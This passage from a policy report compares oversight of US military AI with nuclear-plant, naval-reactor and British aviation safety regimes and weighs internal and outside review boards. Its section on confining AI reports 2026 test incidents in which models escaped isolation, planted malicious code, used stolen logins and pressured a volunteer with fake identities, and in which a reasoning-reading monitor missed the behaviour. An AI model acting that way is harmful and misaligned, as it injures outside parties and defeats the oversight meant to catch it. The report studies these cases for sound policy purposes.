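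The committee on advanced AI has a broad task but no staff or budget of its own. The Pentagon was supposed to set it up by April 1, 2026. At the end of June, Basumallik and colleagues found no public sign that it existed, though the law did not require an announcement.

The bills for fiscal year 2027 would go further. On June 10, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft that would write the directive's review process into law. Liang reports that operators would have to be able to supervise an autonomous weapon, stop it and take manual control. The weapon would record how it selected targets, and the Pentagon would collect data on failures, unintended behavior and near misses in one place. Such records would help answer questions like those raised by the school strike if Congress also applied the requirement to targeting software.

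The Senate draft would also forbid using AI to decide to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It would require the operational test office to check that autonomous weapons work in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. That would be a large new job for an office with half its former staff and a proposed budget cut of two-thirds. The draft still encourages military AI, directing the department to "maximize uses" of the technology. It does not specify what would happen to the directive's waiver.

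The House version leaves more to the Pentagon. It would give the department a year to update its policy, which would have to include procedures for identifying the commanders who authorize, supervise and end an autonomous system's use of force. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that by mid-October the full House had passed its bill, while the Senate's had only cleared committee. Both versions would leave the review of autonomous weapons with officials inside the department.

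## How far the nuclear record applies to AI

The Pentagon reviews its own AI much as DOE reviewed its own plants. But the plants failed for particular reasons, and software is a different kind of hazard from plutonium. The nuclear record therefore applies to military AI only where the same causes are present.

Some of those causes have appeared in other technologies. After the space shuttle Columbia broke apart in 2003, investigators blamed NASA's organization as well as the damage to the wing. A 2004 document published by the DNFSB found similar problems at NNSA. The main one was that responsibility for costs and schedules had been merged with control over technical requirements and waivers. The Pentagon has moved in the same direction by placing Responsible AI under the official who develops new technology.

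### The six causes in defense AI

Military AI programs clearly face pressure to produce. The Pentagon's January 2026 strategy set deadlines for AI development and, as GAO notes, called for metrics on how new AI affects missions. *Pentagon boasts of using AI to write reports mandated by Congress* (2026) cites the Pentagon's technology chief as saying that the number of staff using commercial models through its GenAI.mil service rose from 80,000 in December 2025 to 1.5 million in June 2026.

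However, the military has its own reasons to want AI that works. Uranium dust from Fernald harmed the neighbors without making the bombs any worse, whereas a drone that cannot recognize a tank in rain is less useful to the army that bought it. The incentive to fix a failure is weaker when it harms other people, for instance when a drone finds every tank but also attacks some tractors.

Most of the Pentagon's AI rules are policies that it can waive or rewrite, as DOE could with its old safety orders. Soldiers must also obey the law of war, which no AI policy can waive. But the nuclear plants were also subject to binding law. People could be imprisoned for willful violations under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, and contractors still treated safety orders as goals.

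Suppliers know more about military AI than the officials who oversee it. The Air Force has complained that companies disclose too little about their models. In GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), some federal officials said they had difficulty finding technical experts, such as data scientists, to evaluate contractors' proposals. The Pentagon had not finished identifying its own AI workforce. However, it can choose among more suppliers than the AEC could at a single plant. In May 2026 it announced agreements with eight AI companies to deploy tools on classified networks.

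Secrecy also limits oversight of military AI. When GAO studied generative AI at 12 agencies, it could review lists of AI uses from only 11, because the Pentagon is exempt from the requirement to submit one. Companies can also withhold how they built the models the Pentagon uses, and the Pentagon can classify how it uses them. Some failures, such as the bombing of the girls' school in Iran, are harder to hide than uranium dust, but the public still does not know whether software contributed to that mistake.

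The evidence that the nuclear record applies to AI is weakest for the habit of postponing safety spending. The Pentagon has cut its operational test office and left Responsible AI posts empty, but the cuts are recent, and nobody has publicly traced an accident to the shortage of staff. Delay also poses a different danger for software, which does not corrode as nuclear equipment does. The military may come to depend on a program before anyone has tested it properly.

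Outside reviewers have little power to make the Pentagon act, though it has been more receptive than DOE was in the 1980s. It accepted both of GAO's October 2026 recommendations. The DoD inspector general's *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office* lists one recommendation as closed and another as agreed. But agreeing to a recommendation is only weak evidence that the department will fix the problem. DiNunno concluded from half a century of nuclear reviews that it had been much easier to identify inadequacies than to fix them.

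### Software, enemies and people abroad

At its peak, the weapons complex had about 16 major installations and many smaller ones, according to Offenhauer. An inspector could return to the same tank year after year. In 1987 House investigators found that managers at Savannah River's tritium facility had installed fire sprinklers without connecting them to a water supply, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Workers’ Lives Imperiled, House Panel Says*. Anyone who followed the pipe could have found that fault, but nobody can find most faults in a large AI model by looking at the billions of numbers inside it.

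An AI model is a file that the Pentagon can copy to thousands of computers, along with any flaw in it. The supplier may replace the model a month later, so reviewers who spend six months on one version may approve something that nobody uses anymore. They need to review both the model and how the supplier and the military make changes to it.

Copying also helps reviewers. They can save the exact version they tested and run it thousands of times in simulation without hurting anyone, whereas engineers at Savannah River could not repeatedly melt down a reactor to learn how it failed.

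An enemy will study military AI and try to make it fail, whereas plutonium does not adapt to its safeguards. *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration*, a Federation of American Scientists policy memo on AI in nuclear command systems, describes how an enemy could corrupt a model's training data, hide a flaw in its code, or give it misleading inputs. Large models are hard to inspect, so such tampering could spread unnoticed. A failure rate measured in peacetime tests may therefore be far below the rate in war.

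The people at risk also differ. Fernald's neighbors could sue and vote for Senator Glenn. According to DiNunno, lawsuits led the courts to open the defense nuclear sites to the EPA and state authorities. Many people at risk from a US targeting system live abroad, cannot vote in American elections, and have little chance of suing over combat.

Foreign deaths can still prompt an inquiry. In 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. Brookings' *Assessing ethical AI principles in defense* notes that the Pentagon devoted substantial resources to finding out why. But the Pentagon was examining its own mistake, and only after the deaths. Faulty AI also puts American troops at risk, and their families vote, so friendly fire is likely to create more political pressure than harm to foreign civilians.

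The timing is also less favorable for oversight. DiNunno observed that Americans accepted secrecy at the plants while they felt threatened, then demanded more protection as the Cold War ended. Military AI is expanding during a war and during a technological race with China, so the public may again accept less scrutiny.

AI is easier to oversee than plutonium in one respect, because people outside the military can test it. Millions of civilians use the same commercial models that the military buys, and companies, academics and hobbyists look for their faults. Nobody outside the weapons complex could test a plutonium furnace. Civilian experience is only a partial guide, though, because a model that drafts letters well may be poor at choosing targets. Jane Rathbun, then the Navy's chief information officer, warned that commercial models had "inherent security vulnerabilities" and did not recommend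 them for operational use.

### What counts as safe enough

The Safety Board could compare weapons plants with civilian ones because the NRC had already written many standards for commercial nuclear power. Congress wanted the board to help DOE reach similar standards. Reviewers of military AI have far fewer existing standards to draw on. In 2019 the Defense Innovation Board, a panel that advised the Pentagon, warned that traditional testing was "insufficient" for weapons that keep learning or behave unpredictably. It proposed sorting military AI by risk, adopting mature, low-risk tools quickly and being more cautious with the rest.

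Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that the military should not use this uncertainty to excuse a lower standard. Both work at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry. They start from the work of Chauncey Starr, an engineer on the Manhattan Project who later helped found the study of technological risk. Starr held that engineers should measure a risk, but that a democracy's representatives should decide how much of it to accept. For nuclear power, he proposed a limit of one death a year per 10,000 people.

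Khlaaf and Myers West contend that AI companies have taken over both jobs. The companies test a model's general abilities, or try to provoke harmful answers, and offer the results as evidence of safety. But safety depends on the use. Aviation regulators certify a particular aircraft design against requirements for that type of aircraft, not against a general test for vehicles. Similarly, a high score on puzzles does not show that a model can tell a tank from a school bus. The military should set a limit for each use and require evidence that the system stays within it.

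They illustrate such limits with safety integrity levels, which engineers use for equipment such as emergency shutdown systems. Each level caps the chance that the equipment fails when someone needs it. Testers can estimate how many trials they would need to show that a system meets a cap. If a system fails each trial with probability p, its chance of passing n independent trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls below 5% when n is about 3/p.

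| Safety integrity level | Chance of failure when needed | Trials without a failure to show it meets the cap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% to 10% | About 30 |
| 2 | 0.1% to 1% | About 300 |
| 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | About 3,000 |
| 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% | About 30,000 |

A tester with 30 days before deployment would have to run 1,000 trials a day to reach the highest level. That may be possible in simulation but not with soldiers and vehicles in a field. The trials must also resemble the conditions of use, including an enemy's tricks. After a major update, testers might have to start again.

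The strongest objection to this proposal is that it compares AI with an ideal, when the alternative is often a tired person. Suppose analysts wrongly mark ten trucks in every thousand as tanks, and a program wrongly marks two. A rule that allows only one error in 10,000 would exclude the program and leave civilians exposed to the analysts' higher error rate. Khlaaf and Myers West reject human performance as the standard because AI fails in different and less predictable ways. But an army at war cannot wait the years or decades that they concede a society can take to agree on acceptable risk.

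Failure is also harder to define for a targeting program than for a reactor shutdown system, which either stops the reactor or does not. The program may make a reasonable recommendation from the available evidence and still be wrong, so officials would have to agree on what counts as an error before they could set a limit on errors.

Tests of military AI should include a comparison with human performance, but an average error rate is not enough. Unlike ten analysts, who make different mistakes, ten copies of a program are likely to make the same one, and an enemy who discovers it can exploit it repeatedly. A fair test would compare the program with trained people when an enemy is trying to deceive them, and would count the worst errors separately. The Pentagon does not have to wait decades to begin, because its system safety standard, MIL-STD-882, already sets levels of acceptable risk for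 military equipment.

The limits can also vary by use. The Federation of American Scientists notes that a model of how warheads age carries less operational risk than AI in an early-warning system, though it could leak secrets. The strictest limits make sense for early warning, where a false alarm could help start a nuclear war.

### Whether AI can be confined

Nuclear engineers put dangerous material behind filters, walls and locked doors. The nearest equivalent for AI is an isolated computer network. Several accidents in 2026 tested how well such isolation works. In July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

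Anthropic's own incidents had a simpler cause, a mistake in the setup. In September Anthropic published an assessment of four cases in which Claude models entered real outside systems during hacking exercises. The models had been told they had no internet access, but the mistake had left them connected. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 put malicious code in a public software library, and 15 systems installed it. The model then used login details from one of them to enter a company's database. Anthropic believes none of the four incidents would have happened if the exercises had been isolated as intended.

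The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately allowed internet access during a hacking exercise. Its *Incident Report* describes 122 runs with seven models. In ten runs, the models took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organizations, 17 of them by Claude Mythos 5. In the worst case, the model used fake identities to press a volunteer to accept malicious code into a public software project. The volunteer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. No model broke out of AISI's own protected environment, so the incident is evidence about behavior and monitoring, not about the strength of isolation.

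In these tests, the models had instructions to attack simulated targets, and the testers had removed safeguards that ordinary customers cannot turn off. A military hacking unit might also want a model without those safeguards, so the tests may resemble some military work more closely than they resemble civilian use. Such a unit's cyber weapons are exempt from the Pentagon's senior review.

Isolation can prevent many accidents with military AI, as it does at a nuclear plant, but it is harder to maintain. Nuclear waste can stay in a sealed tank, whereas a targeting program is useless without new images and a way to send its results to an officer. The program could escape through any of these connections, and an enemy could use them to get in. Unlike corroding fuel, a model can also try many routes around a barrier as it pursues its task.

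Escapes can also be hard to detect. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 records of its tests and missed an incident from January, which it found in August. It then searched 481 million records. AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems about three days after the unsanctioned behavior began. Fernald's managers had a similar problem when they did not monitor the air, but a radiation detector could have solved it. One of Anthropic's new monitors, which reads a model's written reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because that reasoning led it to classify the targets as simulated. Other new monitors, which block actions as they happen, reliably caught the behavior in later tests.

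The companies' own knowledge also has limits. Du Pont had listed its reactor accidents, so an overseer with full access could have read the list. But Anthropic's tests before release gave no warning of behavior this severe, and its researchers later found no single root cause. They learned a good deal by rerunning the model from saved points with different evidence. An outside reviewer would need to be able to run such experiments, because the company's files might not contain the answer.

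The incidents undermine Khlaaf and Myers West's 2025 view that worries about models acting autonomously were speculative, but appear to support their doubts about general testing. Anthropic acknowledges that nobody yet knows how to build tests that reliably represent how a model will behave in use.

Both organizations disclosed their accidents far sooner than the weapons plants did. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that AISI disclosed its incident within about a week. The mercury inventory at Y-12 stayed secret for six years. Anthropic also gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, broad access for an independent investigation, and AISI planned a similar review. The Pentagon, however, could classify the record of a comparable accident.

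### Which lessons carry over

The nuclear record's lessons about organizations carry over to military AI almost entirely, because they depend on how people behave under pressure. Officials with a deadline are poor judges of whether to delay for safety, whether they are making tritium or buying drones. Reviewers who depend on a supplier for all their technical knowledge cannot challenge that supplier. Secrecy lets known faults last longer, and officials can easily ignore advice they don't have to answer.

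Lessons about inspection and standards carry over in part. Resident inspectors would still help, but they would need access to software versions, test records and logs more than to buildings. Reviewers can borrow methods from aviation and nuclear engineering, such as setting a limit on risk before testing, but there is not yet a proven set of tests for AI. Isolating AI systems is still worthwhile if someone monitors their connections and assumes that the barrier may fail.

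Nuclear oversight moves too slowly for military AI. The Safety Board's procedure can take about seventeen months from a draft recommendation to a finished repair, and a supplier may replace a model many times in that period. Reviewers also cannot treat one approval as lasting, or assume that a system will fail as often in war as it did in testing. When the people most at risk live in another country, Congress cannot count on them to raise the alarm as neighbors did in Ohio.

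## Reviewers inside the defense establishment

A military organization that polices itself well may not need an outside reviewer. The US Navy regulates its own reactors and reports that it has never had a reactor accident. Britain's Ministry of Defence created its own regulator for military aircraft after a 2006 fire destroyed a plane and killed 14 people. An internal reviewer for AI would also be easier to set up than an outside one, because the Secretary of Defense could create it by directive and staff it with people who already hold clearances. Commanders also could not complain of a veto from outside the chain of command.

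### How the navy regulates its reactors

Naval Reactors is the office that designs, buys and oversees the reactors in American submarines and aircraft carriers. By October 2019, those reactors had run for more than 7,100 reactor-years (one reactor operating for one year). In its own official account, the Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program (2020) reports no reactor accident in that time and no release of radioactivity that harmed people or the environment.

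Outsiders have checked parts of this record. Surveys by the EPA and state governments found that the ships and their bases had no discernible effect on radioactivity in the environment. Yale, New York University and Johns Hopkins studied tens of thousands of submariners and shipyard workers and found no cancer risk linked to radiation. These surveys and studies would probably have detected a slow leak like Fernald's. But the record covers reactors, not ships. Two American nuclear submarines, the Thresher and the Scorpion, sank in the 1960s with everyone aboard, although Breaking Defense's *Ethical AI For War?* says that nobody has put the ships to "the ultimate safety test of sinking them". The program counts neither loss as a reactor accident.

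Admiral Hyman Rickover ran the program for more than 33 years. When he retired in 1982, President Reagan signed an order to preserve the structure Rickover had built, and Congress later wrote the order into law. The order (Reagan Library, 1982) puts one director in charge of both halves of the program, in the navy and in DOE. The director must have a technical background in naval nuclear propulsion, serves for eight years, and has direct access to the Secretary of the Navy and the Secretary of Energy. The secretaries can end the term early only if both agree.

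The long term works in practice. Admiral Frank Caldwell became director in August 2015 and served for more than eight years, according to the US Navy. A director who puts off a repair in the second year is likely to still be in charge when the reactor needs it, whereas an official who expects to leave soon can leave the problem to a successor.

The director has the same double mandate that the Atomic Energy Commission had. The order makes one person responsible both for building and maintaining the reactors and for "prescribing and enforcing" their safety standards. The navy's record therefore cannot be the result of separating safety from production.

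A better explanation is that the overseers know as much as the contractors. Briefing slides from Naval Reactors, made when the fleet had 82 nuclear ships, put the headquarters staff at 380 people. These engineers make all major technical decisions, and their representatives watch the work at laboratories, shipyards and suppliers. Two laboratories work only on naval reactors. Ron O'Rourke of the Congressional Research Service told a House committee in 2014 that the staff was "fully knowledgeable in the technology that it acquires from its contractors". DOE had no comparable staff at the weapons plants.

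The program also controls who operates a reactor. Sailors and officers spend 24 weeks in the classroom and another 24 learning on a working reactor, then qualify again on their own ship. Every officer must pass an engineering examination that headquarters sets, and prospective commanders of nuclear ships must also complete a course there. Rickover held that responsibility had to rest with one identifiable person, because otherwise nobody was really responsible.

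The reactors are small and fairly simple, and they stay stable during power changes without immediate action by the crew. The navy tried a reactor cooled by liquid metal in the submarine Seawolf in 1957, found that pressurized water worked better, and has used it ever since. The navy also has strong reasons to be cautious, because the crew sleeps near the reactor and foreign governments could close their ports after an accident.

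Naval Reactors does take outside advice. The EPA and state officials regularly inspect its land sites under environmental law, and it uses NRC guidance to plan for emergencies. In 2002 the chairman of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, which had observed the training, called it "highly effective". In 2008 the chairman of the Safety Board, which has no authority over the navy's reactors, described the program as a model. The program chose these quotations for its own brochure, so they show that outsiders looked at its work but don't show what those outsiders criticized.

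### Whether military AI meets the same conditions

In 2019 the Defense Innovation Board, a group of outside advisers to the Pentagon, used this record to argue that the military could handle AI safely. Its *AI Principles* cited the nuclear ships as an example of the department's culture of safety and precision, and called that culture a "critical foundation" for AI. Michael McQuade, a board member, told reporters that the department had an enormous history and capacity for "doing complex, dangerous things".

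The argument rests on the achievement of one office, not of the whole department. Until 1975 the AEC was responsible for both the naval reactors and the weapons plants under the same law, but Rickover's standards did not spread to Fernald or Rocky Flats. The navy's record is good evidence for Naval Reactors' arrangements, but the Pentagon's AI would benefit only if the Pentagon copied them.

Congress could easily give an AI safety director an eight-year term. It would be harder to match the protection of the naval director, who answers to two departments, neither of which can act alone. The Pentagon's AI office had no such protection when a deputy secretary demoted it in 2025.

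Matching the contractors' knowledge would take years. The Pentagon's central Responsible AI staff had three people in early 2026. Comparing that with the navy's staff of 380 is somewhat unfair, because Naval Reactors also designs and buys its reactors. But the navy also paid for laboratories that work only on its reactors, whereas the Pentagon buys its most capable models from companies that sell the same models to other customers.

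The military cannot train most users of its AI as thoroughly as the navy trains reactor operators. The navy trained about 142,000 operators in 67 years, whereas the Pentagon's GenAI.mil service gained about 1.4 million users in six months. Most of those users presumably do office work and do not need a year of instruction. Far fewer officers use a targeting program, and the Pentagon could require them to qualify on it and pass an examination before using it in combat.

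Responsibility is also more divided, among CDAO, the services and the three officials who approve an autonomous weapon. The technology changes much faster. The navy designed the reactor in its Virginia-class submarines to last 33 years without refueling, while the Pentagon wants new AI models in use within 30 days of their release.

The navy's history weakens the argument that strict review must be slow. Rickover's group developed a new kind of reactor, trained a crew and sent the Nautilus to sea in less than seven years. He could move fast because the people who judged safety understood the machine and had the authority to decide.

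### The loss of Nimrod XV230

The Nimrod was a British patrol aircraft that the Royal Air Force also used for surveillance over land. On September 2, 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refueling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had most likely escaped and ignited on a hot-air duct. A duct of this kind had burst on another Nimrod in November 2004. Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the government's independent review, said the earlier failure should have been a "wake up call".

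Since September 2002 the ministry's regulations had required a safety case for each military aircraft, meaning a documented argument, with evidence, that its makers and operators have identified the serious hazards and controlled them. For a Nimrod, this meant finding every place where fuel could reach a hot surface and explaining what would prevent a fire.

BAE Systems, the manufacturer, wrote the first two parts of the Nimrod safety case, and the ministry's own project team wrote the third. QinetiQ, a defense technology company, served as independent adviser. The three finished the work in 2005, a year before the fire, and missed the design flaws that had been in the aircraft for years. The review called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" (quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre). It found that BAE had deliberately not told the ministry how much of the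 hazard remained, as The Independent reported. It also found that the ministry had failed in its basic duty to ensure the fleet was safe.

The Haddon-Cave Review listed a common fault of safety cases: they were written to reach the desired answer, that the aircraft is safe. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* reports that auditors tended to check how the document was produced, not whether it was right. On paper, the Nimrod had a manufacturer's analysis, a government check and an independent adviser, but none of the people responsible looked hard enough for the fault.

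Cost-cutting and reorganization had weakened the oversight that should have caught this. *The Nimrod Review* (2009) describes how the ministry's logistics organization came under heavy pressure to cut its costs by 20% in five years. A series of reorganizations followed, which diluted the system for keeping aircraft fit to fly and distracted staff from safety, even though the ministry's safety rules remained in place.

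### A regulator inside the ministry

Haddon-Cave published the review in October 2009 with 84 recommendations. Haddon-Cave (2009) noted in a December statement that the ministry had accepted 80 of them. The most important recommendation was to create a single authority to regulate the safety of all military aircraft. It opened on April 1, 2010, as the Military Aviation Authority, led by a three-star officer.

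The review separated the authority from the people with a reason to keep aircraft flying. The army, navy and air force fly them, and Defence Equipment and Support (DE&S) buys and maintains them. Haddon-Cave wanted the authority to regulate all four and report directly to the second permanent under secretary, one of the ministry's most senior civil servants. An air force commander who disliked a ruling would therefore have no power over the person who made it. The ministry also named "duty holders", who are personally accountable for the safety of the aircraft under their control, so the authority could set the rules without taking over responsibility for each flight.

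Unlike the US Safety Board, the authority can make rules that bind the services. But it is less independent, because the ministry appoints its leaders and pays its staff. If the defense secretary and the senior officials all wanted an aircraft in service, they could pressure anyone in the authority.

There is little public evidence of how well the MAA has worked. The MAA External Audit Panel compared the authority's progress in 2012 with Haddon-Cave's recommendations. This tested whether the ministry had made the promised changes, which is easier to establish than whether flying became safer. Twenty years after the fire, DE&S credited the review with far-reaching improvements in safety and accountability, but the authority regulates DE&S. Accidents that kill a whole crew are also rare, so even a long period without one would be weak evidence of improvement. The British case is therefore better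 evidence of how internal review deteriorates than of how well the reform worked.

### Britain's rules for military AI

The UK Ministry of Defence has not created a similar authority for AI. It relies on JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (November 2024), a directive that covers more than the Pentagon's rules on autonomous weapons do. It applies to software that recognizes objects in surveillance images and to programs that suggest courses of action, so a British targeting aid has to go through the directive's process even if an officer makes every decision.

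Each use of AI receives a risk rating that determines who must approve it. The service or agency concerned can approve minor and moderate risks. Major risks go to a department-wide body, such as the committees that approve military requirements and investments. Severe and critical risks go to the second permanent under secretary and, in exceptional cases, to ministers. If a system behaves outside acceptable limits, its users must take it out of service until officials have reviewed it.

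The rating measures the risk that would remain if every safeguard worked as intended, so a team that trusts its safeguards too much can give a dangerous system a moderate rating and keep it away from senior officials. The Nimrod's history illustrates this weakness. The directive recommends, but does not require, an independent ethics check for large or risky projects.

Each UK defense organization must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who makes sure the organization has procedures for managing AI risk. Every year its board sends the second permanent under secretary a statement of assurance backed by evidence. By October 2025, 17 organizations had appointed these officers, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025). The officers do not test or certify systems. Nearly all work for organizations that want to use the AI, whereas the aviation authority is separate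 from the armed services.

The ministry acknowledges that it has far to go. The directive's cover note calls the requirements an "aiming point" because many of the tools for meeting them did not yet exist. The 2025 report called the work "formative" and identified the shortage of qualified people as the biggest problem in all the organizations, some of which knew too little about AI to judge what suppliers offered.

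Others have found similar gaps. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* points out that the directive requires users to monitor a model's performance, but contracts do not yet set out this duty in concrete terms. PulseAugur's *UK Defence faces AI assurance hurdles with JSP 936 directive* reports that in 2026 Callum Cockburn and Sam Farrow identified eight areas where JSP 936 is difficult to apply, including managing evidence and how people work with AI. A practitioners' handbook published that year gives developers templates for recording a model's purpose, performance and limits. Its section on law and ethics was unfinished when Whittaker described it in *AI and Defence*.

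Britain's Ministry of Defence has also taken outside advice on AI ethics since 2021, from a panel that includes academics, industry experts and critics. The panel helped write the ministry's ethical principles and has reviewed real cases. It had met only ten times by October 2025, which is often enough to comment on a policy but too seldom to examine the systems it covers.

### What an internal AI authority would need

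The US Navy makes the same person responsible for building reactors and judging their safety, while British military aviation separates the two jobs. Combining them works for reactors because one office controls a single technology from design to disposal. The Pentagon has hundreds of uses for AI, many of them based on commercial models, and no single office could design all the systems. An AI authority would therefore have to be separate from the offices that develop, buy and use the systems, as the British regulator is.

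The authority would need the power to keep a dangerous system out of service and to withdraw one already in use. That power should cover targeting aids as well as autonomous weapons. Office tools could go into use without its approval, so its staff could concentrate on the few systems that can get people killed.

The authority should follow the navy's example by having a director with a long term and a technical staff. Congress would have to create the director's post by law, or the next secretary could abolish it. Because no second department shares control of military AI, the law could instead require the secretary to give Congress written reasons before removing the director. The authority would also need enough engineers to rerun a supplier's tests and design harder ones, and contracts that give them the model versions and logs. Even then, it could not do everything itself. CNA, a research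 organization that studied AI safety for the Navy, concluded that the technical risks would require work with industry and academia.

The main advantage of an office inside the Pentagon over an outside board would be access. With clear backing from the Secretary, the office would face fewer disputes like the Safety Board's with DOE, and it could examine a software update in days because its staff would already be on the classified networks.

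### How it would most likely fail

That backing is also the weak point, because a Secretary in a hurry to deploy AI would still appoint the authority's leaders, set its budget and hear appeals against its decisions. He could weaken it without openly overruling it. For example, he could leave posts empty, add faster adoption to its duties, or decide that some of its work was redundant, as Hegseth did when he halved the Pentagon's operational test office. British airworthiness declined in much the same way before 2006, through cuts and reorganizations that each had a respectable purpose.

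The authority would probably keep up its paperwork longer than its other work. With too few engineers to run its own tests, it would come to depend on documents from suppliers and project teams, and its staff would check that each file was complete. Every system might then have a risk rating, a safety case and a signature, as the Nimrod aircraft did.

In Britain, the deaths of 14 servicemen exposed the problem, and the government asked an independent lawyer to investigate and publish his findings. An authority overseeing military AI could deteriorate for longer before anyone outside noticed. If a targeting program contributed to the deaths of civilians abroad, the proof might be in classified logs held by the department that had approved the program.

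## Reviewers outside the defense establishment

A reviewer outside the Pentagon would not depend on the Secretary of Defense for its leaders or budget. It would still need documents the Pentagon holds, and in most designs the president would choose its members. It could be an advisory board, a rights board, an accident investigator, a regulator, or a group of civilian evaluators working inside AI companies or the Pentagon. The United States has tried each of these in some field, so there is evidence of how they work and fail.

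### An advisory board on the nuclear model

An advisory board for military AI would examine systems, demand records, and send recommendations to the Secretary of Defense, who would have to respond. The closest precedent is the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board. The Department of Energy accepted most of its advice, but by 2026 the board had lost most of its members and much of its access.

Members of the Safety Board long maintained that advice worked better than regulation. According to Offenhauer, Eggenberger told the Senate in the board's third year that the board's recommendations were in many ways "stronger" than anything a regulator could do. He explained that the board dealt directly with Secretary James Watkins, who took safety seriously and had told his staff to cooperate. This was probably true of Watkins, but a board that depends on a willing Secretary can lose its influence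 when a new one takes office.

The members also thought their own powers mattered less than the quality of DOE's engineers. Without enough experts, DOE could not be "a demanding customer" of its contractors, no matter what an outside board told it. An AI board would find the same problem at the Pentagon, whose central Responsible AI program was understaffed. The board's early recommendations might have to address hiring as much as weapons.

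An advisory board costs little to run. The Safety Board cost about $17 million a year in the late 1990s, which the Senate Armed Services Committee put at a tenth of one percent of spending on atomic defense. It also kept its experts. Three of its five original members were still there a decade later, and DiNunno, who joined in 1992, had worked for Rickover and then for the AEC. An AI board might struggle to find similar people. Many engineers who have built large models work for companies that sell to the Pentagon or own shares in those companies, so the Safety Board's rule against financial ties would exclude them.

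An AI board's staff could hold security clearances, but commercial secrets might be harder to obtain than military ones. Contractors have a weaker duty to cooperate with the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board than the Department of Energy does, so Congress would have to give an AI board a direct right to suppliers' model versions, test results and logs.

A military AI board would also hear less from the public. In 1994 the Safety Board held nine hearings on its own effectiveness, eight of them near nuclear sites, where neighbors and workers could attend. A targeting program has no comparable local community, so the AI board would have to seek complaints from soldiers, aid workers and the suppliers' engineers.

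Neither version of the 2027 defense authorization bill would create such a board. The board would need a faster formal procedure than the Safety Board's to keep up with software.

### A rights board

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) reviews whether the government's counterterrorism programs do too much damage to privacy and civil liberties. It dates from 2007 and has five members, no more than three from the same party. It covers military and civilian programs, at home and abroad, but not covert operations. Like the Safety Board, it can recommend changes but cannot order them.

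The board's formal powers give it good access to secrets. It can read classified files, question officials and take a dispute to the head of an agency. To obtain documents from a company, it needs the attorney general to issue a subpoena. Just Security's *An Oversight Model for AI in National Security*, written during the Biden administration, notes that the board had not complained in its reports of trouble getting information.

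The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's best work made secret programs public. The board explained how the National Security Agency collected records of Americans' phone calls in bulk, and how agencies searched for Americans in messages they had gathered without a warrant. It used the agencies' own files to assess whether these programs were effective, and it recommended reforms. It did less well with XKeyscore, another National Security Agency program. One of its members criticized the board for not trying to declassify its report on that program.

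The PCLOB was always small for its job. In 2023 it had a budget of $12.3 million and 25 employees, only one of them listed as a technologist. The government spent an estimated $175 billion on counterterrorism in 2018, so the PCLOB had about one dollar for every $14,000 of the activity it was meant to oversee. The Safety Board's budget was about fourteen times as large relative to the activity it oversaw. The PCLOB's chair was its only full-time member, and most members left after about three years. In its first 16 years or so, the PCLOB published eight reports on counterterrorism programs and four follow-ups.

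Just Security proposes either extending the mandate of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board to all AI in national security systems or creating a similar body. The reviewer would cover the systems that the White House exempts from its civilian AI rules. Agencies would have to notify it of every existing and planned system. Its full-time members would include machine learning experts, and they could examine training data, test results and the models themselves. They could advise an agency to stop using a system whose risks outweighed its benefits, and they would have to seek declassification of their reports.

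A board like the PCLOB would suit some military AI better than others. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was partly about mass surveillance of Americans, the kind of question the PCLOB was built to answer. But its mandate is to weigh privacy and liberty, and in practice it has concentrated on people in the United States. A targeting program can mistake a school for a barracks without violating anyone's privacy. To judge that risk, a rights board would need weapons testers on its staff and a broader legal mandate.

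The board lost most of its members in January 2025. According to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*, a White House official emailed Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten on January 21 and gave them two days to resign. They refused, and the president removed them. Nextgov's *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body* (2025) reports that he also removed a third Democrat, Sharon Bradford Franklin. The removals left one Republican on the board, too few for a quorum, according to Midpage's *Travis LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties* (2025).

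LeBlanc and Felten sued. The Record's *Firings of intelligence oversight board members were illegal, judge rules* reports that Judge Reggie Walton ruled for them in May 2025, writing that an unlimited power to fire members would make the board "beholden to the very authority it is supposed to oversee". The D.C. Circuit (2025), the federal appeals court in Washington, suspended the ruling while it considered the government's appeal. It reasoned that the president can generally remove such officers at will unless a statute clearly limits that power, and that this statute did not.

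The Supreme Court then made the problem much wider in June 2026, when it ruled 6–3 that President Trump could lawfully fire a member of the Federal Trade Commission without cause, overturning a 1935 precedent (NPR, *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent*, 2026). Schonfeld (2026), in *Supreme Court strengthens Trump's firing power at independent agencies*, expects the decision to affect roughly two dozen multi-member agencies. The PCLOB case was still before the appeals court in November, when James (2026), in *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*, urged the judges to preserve the board's independence.

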